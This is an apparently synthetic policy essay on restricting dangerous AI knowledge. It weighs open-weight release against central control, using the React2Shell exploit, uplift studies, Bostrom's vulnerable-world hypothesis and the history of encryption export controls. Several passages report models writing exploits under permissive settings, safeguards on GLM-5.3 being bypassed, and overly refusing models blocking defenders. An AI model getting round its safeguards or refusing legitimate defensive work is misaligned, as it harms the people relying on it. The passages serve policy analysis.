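# Can selective restriction of dangerous AI-enabled knowledge avoid both tyranny and chaos?

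## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Selective restriction of AI is a policy of limiting only the most dangerous capabilities or data, and only for some users, while the rest stays open. Its supporters offer it as a middle course between giving everyone unconditional access to the strongest AI systems and letting a few companies or governments control them. With unconditional access, some people would use the systems to attack networks or make weapons, while the few in control of a closed system may abuse their power. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity and biology, where the knowledge used to protect people can often be used to harm them.

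### One request from two kinds of people

On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, free software that programmers use to build websites. Four days later the React team (2025), in *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*, announced a repair and rated the flaw 10.0, the top of the severity scale. Without logging in, anyone could run their own program on an affected server by sending it a specially made message. The flaw soon became known as React2Shell.

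*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports how GPT‑5.5, OpenAI's newest model in May 2026, responded to a request for a working exploit, a program that breaks in through this flaw. With the ordinary settings, either a filter flagged the chat or the model declined and offered substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions. With the settings OpenAI reserves for security workers it has vetted, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live web address, GPT‑5.5 declined even for vetted users, but a more permissive version, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, built the tool and broke into a test server. The settings differed in how far OpenAI trusted the user; it had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5.

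A defender has good reason to want the exploit, because repairs can fail. On 11 December, *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React team, 2025) disclosed two further flaws that researchers had found while trying to break the previous week's repair. The first fix for one of them was incomplete, so people who had just updated had to update again. Attackers want the same program to break into systems. The Record's *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers say* describes groups linked to the Chinese state using the original flaw by the evening after its disclosure. Many of the exploits then in circulation did not work, and Amazon's researchers watched one attacker make 116 attempts in about an hour. A model that could supply a working exploit would have saved that attacker some of this effort.

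The exploit is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Its code doesn't show whether the person running it owns the server. OpenAI also describes cyber work in general as dual-use, since attack and defence often draw on the same knowledge.

### How much an answer adds

Whether a model's answer matters depends on its uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to do something compared with what they could do without the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift by giving difficult problems from eight test sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some worked with AI models and some with the internet alone, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to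 6.87).

Marginal risk is a different quantity, though people often confuse the two. It is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps: specifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, showing what risk the model adds, assessing how hard that added risk is to defend against, and stating the assumptions.

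In May 2026, the threat from React2Shell was a break-in to a server whose owner had not installed the fix, which had been available since 3 December 2025. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a working exploit was public by 4 December, and that a module for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, was available a day later. A refusal five months afterwards therefore withheld very little from an attacker who could use a search engine. It may have hindered an attacker who needed the public exploit adapted to a particular server, but anyone assessing the refusal would have to guess whether it did, and should say so.

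The same calculation gives a different result for a flaw whose repair was published this morning and for which nobody has yet published an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave AI models without internet access the published repairs for 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the version containing that repair. An attacker with an exploit must still find targets, deliver it and avoid detection, but writing the exploit used to be the step that needed scarce experts. A rule that treats requests to write an exploit for a published flaw as equally dangerous, no matter how long ago the repair came out, will be wrong much of the time.

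Uplift can be large while marginal risk is small. Suppose a novice succeeds at some task 10% of the time with the internet, 38% with last year's model and 40% with a new one. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with the internet but adds only two percentage points compared with the model already in circulation. Supporters of its release will cite the two points and opponents the fourfold rise, and both figures are correct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that successive releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. For example, ten releases that each add two points would add twenty in total. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, since users can later modify the model and weaken its protections.

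That last worry concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine its output. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Users reach a closed model, such as GPT‑5.5, only through a service that its developer or a partner runs, so the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or change the rules. Anyone with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. Once an open-weight model can write a given exploit, a closed model's refusal to write it protects very little. The refusal is therefore useful for roughly the lead time, which is the interval between a capability's appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

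### What kind of help it is

"Dangerous knowledge" covers at least four things that a model can provide, and a restriction does not work equally well on all of them.

A model may repeat what is already published, such as the list of React versions with the flaw. Withholding such information from one model's users delays an attacker by about a minute.

AI may also give people practical skill. The novices whom Zhang and colleagues studied could have found most of the relevant facts online, but the models helped them use those facts. Some skills are hard to learn from text, however. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, in which participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Keeping cells free of contamination, for example, may be a skill people have to learn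 by watching.

The AI may do the work itself as an agent, which is a system that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no supervision. Claude Mythos Preview worked this way on the Firefox flaws. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices working with the same kind of model, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the results worse. Where that holds, an attacker's lack of expertise is no longer much of an obstacle.

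Finally, a model may discover something nobody knew. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing them was fairly safe because they affected no system in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. The usual argument that an attacker could look the knowledge up does not apply, because no search engine has it. Another laboratory may still find the weaknesses, since they lie in the mathematics itself, but secrecy gives people time to replace the weak systems.

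### Harris's two axes

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, drew the wider choice as a graph in *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk of 9 April 2025. Along one axis, AI's power spreads to individuals, businesses, scientists and developing countries. Harris calls this direction "Let It Rip" and expects it to end in chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, more vulnerable infrastructure and new dangers from biology. Along the other axis, power gathers in states or very rich companies. He calls this "Lock It Down" and thinks it would probably end in dystopia, with extreme concentrations of wealth and power, and surveillance everywhere. Harris complains that people who favour either direction avoid talking about where it leads, and he recommends a "narrow path" on which "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level".

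The picture is a good one, but it gives little guidance on how to follow the path. Harris names limits on manipulative AI companions for children, product liability, campaigning against pervasive surveillance, and protection for whistleblowers. Each may be worth having, but OpenAI could not use any of them, or the principle about power and responsibility, to decide whether to write the React exploit for a particular stranger. The talk aimed to persuade people that the present course was unacceptable, and Harris did not claim to know the alternative in detail. In March 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris still treated misuse, concentrated power and surveillance as open questions. Harris also notes that the whole scheme assumes people can control AI, and doubts that they can. Deciding who may use a system does not address that doubt.

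### Chaos and tyranny, defined so that one could find them

In this report, chaos means that misuse by many unaccountable actors causes harm faster than society can prevent or repair it. In cybersecurity, that would mean attackers break into more computer systems each month than owners secure or restore, and the backlog keeps growing. A burst of break-ins after one disclosure, like the one in December 2025, is not enough. A warning sign, short of chaos, is that exploits can be ready before repairs are installed. Using Microsoft's automatic update service as a guide, Xiao and colleagues estimate that a Windows repair takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled machines, and that forced restarts come only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished eight full exploits of Windows flaws before the first machine had the update.

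In biology, a backlog is the wrong measure because one released pathogen can spread by itself. The number of actors still matters because each one adds to the chance of a catastrophe. If 1,000 people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Before a catastrophe, one can observe how many people have the means to cause it and how well society could cope. Bengio and colleagues divide this capacity to cope, or resilience, into the ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards.

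Tyranny here means that those who control access can use that control to dominate, exclude or watch others without an effective check. This is narrower than Harris's dystopia, which also includes great inequality of wealth. The gatekeeper is the company or public body that decides who gets access, and it should be judged by what it is able to do, whether or not it has done it yet. That requires knowing whether rejected applicants can appeal to someone else, who reads the record of users' requests and for what purposes, and whether outsiders would find out if the gatekeeper refused a competitor or a critic and could reverse the decision. A pharmacist who demands a prescription restricts access but is not a tyrant, because the rules are public and other people enforce them against the pharmacist too.

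Tyranny and chaos need separate tests, because a policy can produce both, or reduce one without increasing the other. Imagine a government that allows only two companies to offer the strongest models, requires every user to prove their identity, stores all requests and provides no appeal. Then an open-weight model of similar strength appears abroad, and attackers download it. A hospital's security team that failed the identity check has no approved tool to test its own servers, and the two companies still hold everybody's records. The country now has a good deal of both chaos and tyranny. Theft could produce the same result, because a stolen model might come without any of its safeguards. Other measures, such as faster software updates, reduce chaos without giving anyone new power.

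### Where someone can limit access

A policy against both tyranny and chaos will probably combine several measures, which makes it a mixed strategy in the everyday sense. In game theory, a mixed strategy means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as when a goalkeeper dives left half the time. If a company refused exploit requests at random, an attacker could just ask again. The measures discussed here all operate together, at up to five points.

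1. **Training data.** A developer can remove dangerous material before the model learns from it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may cost some useful abilities. The gap in the model's knowledge goes with it when the developer publishes the weights.

2. **Weights.** The developer can keep them private, sell access through a service, let customers adapt the model on the developer's own machines, or publish. Only the last step is irreversible. Private weights need guarding, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, although they knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

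3. **Answers.** In a targeted refusal, a model declines a narrow class of requests and answers the rest. A safeguard classifier, a separate program, can also check requests and answers and block those it judges dangerous. Either can err by over-refusal, which blocks a legitimate request, or by under-refusal, which answers a harmful one.

4. **Users.** Under tiered access, different levels of capability carry different conditions. A trusted-access programme loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and work someone has checked, as OpenAI did for the React exploit. The wider aim is often differential access: shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Limits on users, like limits on answers, hold only while the developer keeps the weights.

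5. **Physical materials.** A biological weapon needs ingredients as well as instructions, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers ask for. This works whichever model the customer consulted, including a downloaded one. Software attacks have no equivalent stage, since all that the React exploit requires is a computer and a connection.

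## The case for open access

In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter in favour of open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published the following month, explains part of the appeal. A downloaded model is the only kind users can really own, whereas they can use a closed one only on its developer's terms. If AI becomes central to the economy, that could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

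Supporters of open access have different motives. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who builds such models, mentions investors with companies to protect, scientists, people who distrust any single group with so much power, and people who ask why anyone should control the technology at all. Their shared argument is roughly that limiting who holds a general-purpose tool does not make it safe, and gives power to whoever sets the limits. They expect most people to use an open model to build and protect things, and these people to far outnumber the attackers. They also argue that much of what a new model offers an attacker is already available, and that outsiders can examine an open model but have to take a closed one largely on trust. A person can accept some of these premises without the others, and some have held up better over time.

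### Howard's argument from power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responds to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the strongest models. He starts by observing that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can build a computer that cannot be used to send a blackmail threat, so a regulator who wants a guarantee against misuse must keep the model itself out of public hands and let people reach it only through a narrow service.

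The company's staff keep the full model, which can do more than the service and helps them build the next one sooner. That advantage becomes more valuable as AI gets stronger, so everyone who wants power tries to get it too. Rich firms and governments train their own models, at a cost Howard put at about $100 million in 2023. Others steal the weights or bribe someone for them, and the ambitious find jobs at the companies or on the licensing board. Since people can pool home computers to train a model, a state determined to stop all this would have to watch them as well. Howard expects a society in which the rich and the unscrupulous hold the most powerful technology and everyone else gets the "safe" version.

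Howard's belief that weights leak easily seems to be in tension with the idea of a lasting monopoly, which would require control to work. Howard would presumably answer that a leaky monopoly may be the worst arrangement of all, because a thief gets the model and a schoolteacher doesn't. That is plausible for a model stolen in secret, but much less so once somebody posts the stolen copy online.

Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Models that build exploits without human help make that timeline harder to rely on. But they don't weaken the argument from power, which gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

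Howard's argument, however, is against licensing AI development. Howard would regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers. A company whose model refuses to write one exploit but answers nearly everything else withholds very little general power from its users. People inside the company can still use an unrestricted model, so Howard's worry about insiders fully applies to them.

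Both sides have money at stake. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many small customers train and run models on its chips and none is strong enough to design chips of its own.

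### What defenders can do with an open model

Saxe (2026) states the premise about numbers most confidently, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe*. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe adds that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation. Such attackers therefore have little to gain from AI, while defenders have strong reason to adopt it quickly because they are losing.

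Having more defenders helps less than this argument suggests, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, and a bank's hundred security engineers don't protect a hospital that has two. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that military and industry speakers at a Vanderbilt University summit expected attackers to have the advantage at first. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the balance between attack and defense varies from tool to tool and that policy can shift it, which seems right. Saxe's own proposal also has conditions. It would make the best closed models widely available, but with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response.

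Defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can restrict. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an attack that users of a closed model launched by accident. Guardrails made other closed models useless to the defenders, but an open-weight model helped. This is good evidence that over-refusal hampers defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for giving the model to everyone, since the defenders might have managed with a closed model whose developer had vetted them beforehand.

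The argument from scrutiny comes from open-source software, where many people can read the code and report its flaws. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research on how models work requires the weights, and that closed developers regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Openness also guards against monoculture, in which a single flaw affects everyone who depends on the same product, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer chips. But releasing the weights doesn't reveal the training data or how people use the model. The comparison with software also fails for misuse, because the owner of a web server wants its flaws fixed, while attackers have no reason to install a corrected version of a model that helps them.

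Another argument concerns what society should do if capable models spread whatever anyone decides. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such models to stay widely available. They favour a broad range of defences and want resilience, which they call the most neglected, to become central. Resilience is attractive because it works no matter who supplied the attacker's help. Saxe lists measures of this kind for cybersecurity, none of which requires anyone to decide who may be trusted with a model: a second proof of identity at login, no administrator pages open to the internet, no software with known flaws, and accounts that can do only what their owners need.

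The difficulty comes from another of the three authors' theses, that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. If so, hospitals and water companies will also be slow to become resilient, while a gang of five can adopt a new model over a weekend. The essay accepts that slowing change can gain valuable time, and objects only to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. On that reading, a temporary restriction could be one way to gain time for building resilience.

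### Marginal risk, worked through

People can investigate whether an open model adds much danger, usually with the six-step method of Kapoor and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026, is a good model to try it on.

The assessor first names a specific threat, such as a criminal gang that turns newly published security patches into exploits and attacks companies that are slow to update. "Hacking" is too vague. The assessor then works out what the gang can already do with public exploits, hired help and older open models. If Saxe is right about skilled teams, a moderately skilled gang may gain a good deal from GLM-5.3, while a state's hackers may gain almost nothing. Third, the assessor considers the defences already in place, such as automatic updates and network monitoring.

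Most assessments fall short at the fourth step, evidence of the added risk. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and never succeeded against the safeguarded models of Anthropic, their employer. Even setting aside that a competitor ran the tests, they measure how readily GLM-5.3 helps, while the added risk depends on how much difference that help makes. To measure that, someone would have to give the gang's tasks to two similar groups, one with GLM-5.3 and one with the best earlier open model, and compare the results.

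In the fifth step, the assessor judges how hard it is to defend against the added risk. It may be easy if an update fixes the vulnerability, but very hard if the target is a hospital scanner that nobody updates. Finally, the assessor writes down the assumptions, for instance that the gang can afford the hardware.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in 2024. They found the evidence too thin to judge most of them, and considered the marginal risk from automated bug-finding low. Models like GLM-5.3 have made that judgment outdated. The researchers' method of estimating the risk a model adds beyond existing tools has held up better, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that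 the method also sets no exact criteria, so someone else must decide whether the added risk is too high.

Its main weakness is the accumulation of risk that Bengio and colleagues describe, which happens because the baseline moves with each release. Let R<sub>n</sub> be the total risk after the nth release. The method measures R<sub>n</sub> − R<sub>n−1</sub>, the risk that the latest release adds. Developers can keep every one of these differences below a small limit ε while the total climbs towards R<sub>0</sub> + nε, which has no upper bound as n grows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that companies don't share a baseline. A second check would catch the accumulation by comparing R<sub>n</sub> − R<sub>0</sub>, the risk added since a fixed date, with a limit chosen in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for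 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues against counting every model in circulation as part of the baseline, because some of them never had adequate safeguards.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would raise a novice's chance of carrying out some attack from 40% to 50%. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, given the other's release. Both models pass, and the risk rises by ten percentage points even though, by this measure, neither company caused the increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated that if companies count their competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

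### The encryption precedent

Supporters of open access often say that governments have tried selective restriction before. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department. Officials wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments and criminals. For mass-market software they readily approved only short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the encryption on a message from the weaker version in eight days, using other people's computers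 when they were idle.

Strong encryption spread beyond the United States despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters printed the source code (the program as programmers write it) and sent the books overseas. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt a later version of the program from them.

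Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley when the dispute began, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, including its source code. The State Department said he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules so that companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review, and anyone could post public source code after notifying the authorities.

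In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on weak, export-grade encryption, which the software still supported long after the export rules had changed.

So the restriction failed to contain the technology, cost American companies sales, and left ordinary users less secure. The ease of copying carries over to AI, since model weights are files. But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and its spread makes nobody's server easier to break into, although the police lose some evidence. As more people become able to generate exploits, those who are slow to update their software become less safe. The precedent therefore fits a model used to check its owner's code much better than one used to attack a stranger's. Even within cryptography, publishing a cipher differs from publishing a way to break one, and AI companies are now keeping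 some ways of breaking ciphers to themselves.

Zimmermann's program also ran on a home computer and drew on published mathematics, whereas few organisations can train a leading AI model, so there are fewer places from which one can leak. The legal argument is also weaker for model weights. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that programmers read source code and use it to express ideas to each other, but nobody reads a trillion numerical parameters for that purpose.

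### Lambert's reassessment

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners, and some commentators concluded that an open-weight equivalent would be intolerable. Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open access, replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people had said similar things about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. By Lambert's admittedly rough estimate, running a model of that size might take around a hundred specialised chips and cost $10,000 a day, so most people who downloaded it could not use it. Lambert allowed that hacking might turn out to be a red line for open release.

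The same essay called it "a total blessing" that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 18 months, because the delay allowed for both safety and a healthy open ecosystem. This is a large concession, because a lag helps safety only if the leading developers keep their weights private and someone uses the extra time. This version of the case for openness therefore depends on other people's restrictions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* has since measured the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, the short end of Lambert's range.

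By early October GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of harm. Lambert now wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no step change. The warnings of crippled infrastructure could be tested and proved wrong, and Lambert expected that they would be. A month was a short time to judge by, since criminals also need time to learn new tools.

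A wave of critical software flaws and reported break-ins followed. Lambert (2026) revisits the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October. Lambert checked what the other side had said in April and found some of it exaggerated, such as a podcast host's "actual disaster", and some of it reasonable. Lambert admits that "fine" needed a definition and that some safety researchers deserved more credit for predicting a period of instability. Lambert now expects a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software.

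Lambert "largely" stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it. Lambert still believes that people are good at muddling through, that open models provide some balance, and that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited, but a real attacker would still have had to get victims to visit it. This position is defensible and more modest than "fine". It predicts damaging disruption but not collapse, and a supporter of restriction could accept that prediction and still want to prevent the damage.

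### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to open release is that it cannot be undone, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). An open developer usually cannot see who is using its model or cut off criminals. If it underestimated the harm, it can correct for that in its next model, but the released one stays in circulation.

One reply is that the power to recall a model is itself dangerous. Lambert and Xu (2026) recount in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign hospital that relied on one of those models to check its network would have lost access to the model overnight, whereas a downloaded copy would have kept working.

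The best reply to the concern that open release is irreversible is that withholding a model may only delay that outcome. If another developer will publish a similar model in six months, withholding this one gains six months. Releasing a model that matches what people can already download makes almost nothing irreversible that wasn't so before. This is a strong defence of releasing the second or fifth model at a given level of capability, but it does little to justify releasing the first, because its developer gives up those six months on everyone's behalf.

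Astral Codex Ten is neutral on open weights and expects them to prove unsustainable, but would still wait before restricting them. It argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react to them quickly, so the first serious harm would bring a ban long before society collapsed. It extends this argument to biology because it expects AI to double the effect of an attack before multiplying it a thousandfold. It concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. A ban also couldn't recall existing copies of the model that prompted it. Owners can repair their software after a wave of hacking even if the attackers keep their copies, but there may be no equivalent repair after a pandemic, and the next person who wanted to start one could use the same model.

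## The case for central control

The case for central control starts from harms like a pandemic, which one person might begin and nobody could undo. Because a single success is enough, such a harm could happen even if most people are decent and defenders outnumber attackers. Someone has to be able to stop almost every attempt, and supporters of central control doubt that anything weaker than a strong public authority could do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general and discusses AI mainly as a means of surveillance.

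### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and they cannot uninvent a technology.

Atomic bombs have done harm without destroying civilization because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery quiet. But he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have revealed the secret. If the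 government had closed every physics department, the idle students would have tried to guess the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the authorities might have confiscated glass, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot after the first few cities were destroyed.

The hypothesis itself is more careful than the story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which is roughly the present one, has three features:

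- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have the usual human variety of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

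Devastation could then come about in four ways.

| Bostrom's label | Who causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups, because mass destruction has become easy | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors with strong incentives to use a destructive ability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
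| Type 2b | A great many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | Nobody on purpose, because the technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Limiting what an AI model does for its users mainly helps against easy nukes and similar threats. It would do little to stop two superpowers from attacking each other, and they would probably have their own models anyway. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. Civilisation would probably survive many such teams if each produced one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but it might not last more than a few years if a team could produce a pathogen that kills billions.

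### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom finds most possible remedies too weak to work in general. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Censorship is "at best a stopgap measure", because other people will rediscover what the censor hides. Guarding the ingredients works only when they are scarce, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every individual, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

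To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global output.

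Bostrom argues that only much stronger policing and global governance would give civilisation a *general* ability to survive black balls. This is one reason to want them, and the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He does not propose the tag, and deliberately gave it an Orwellian name as a reminder of how else governments could use it. He also says the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against such powers.

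In practice, Bostrom suggests starting with much more modest measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and rules requiring biotechnology suppliers to know their customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, which would replace the open sale of DNA synthesis machines. This is selective restriction applied to equipment. Bostrom cautions that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may not last.

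The paper does lean towards control on timing. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a clear threat could come with only days of warning, so a government that waits for one may act too late. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. The hope in Astral Codex Ten that governments will react to a first, survivable disaster depends on the warning being longer. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early draft of the paper, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

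### Why a small leak matters

Suppose N people could carry out a catastrophic attack, each has a yearly probability p of trying, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The expected number of catastrophes a year is N × p × s. If a million people had the capability and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the expected number of attempts would be one a year. If every attempt succeeded, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be e<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in 22,000.

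Suppose a restriction takes the ability away from 99% of these people. The remaining 10,000 would make one attempt a century on average, and the chance of at least one within 50 years would be 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%. To bring that down to 5%, the restriction would have to stop 99.9% of them. In cybersecurity, cutting 10,000 break-ins to 100 would be a great success, because owners can repair 100 systems. The same 99% reduction would not be enough for a pathogen that could kill billions, because a single attack could be the worst event in history.

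Bostrom gives another reason why modest reductions disappoint: nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose 100,000 people are both willing and able to attack, and the probability for the number needed is spread evenly across the five powers of ten from 1 to 100,000. Halving the attackers helps only if the number needed is between 50,000 and 100,000. That range is 0.3 of a power of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 5, or 6%. (Bostrom suggests 5% or 10%.) Cutting the attackers to 100 would reduce the risk by 60%. To reduce this kind of risk substantially, a restriction has to cut the number of capable people by a factor of ten or more.

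The inputs to these calculations are guesses. Multiplying N by p assumes that ability and motive are unrelated, but people who spend ten years learning microbiology may be less inclined to mass murder than the average person, and easier to monitor. The more of the skilled work AI does, the weaker that protection becomes, because the people capable of an attack become more like the general population. s may also be low. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons, but neither killed on anything like the scale Bostrom has in mind.

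The arithmetic also supports partial control, a point its users tend to overlook. Cutting attempts from one a year to one a century is an enormous gain if people use the century to develop vaccines and cleaner indoor air. But the 99% reduction may not last. If 100 researchers know a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. A single publication restores the ability to everyone who had lost it, as would one posted copy of a model's weights.

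### Whether a middle course exists

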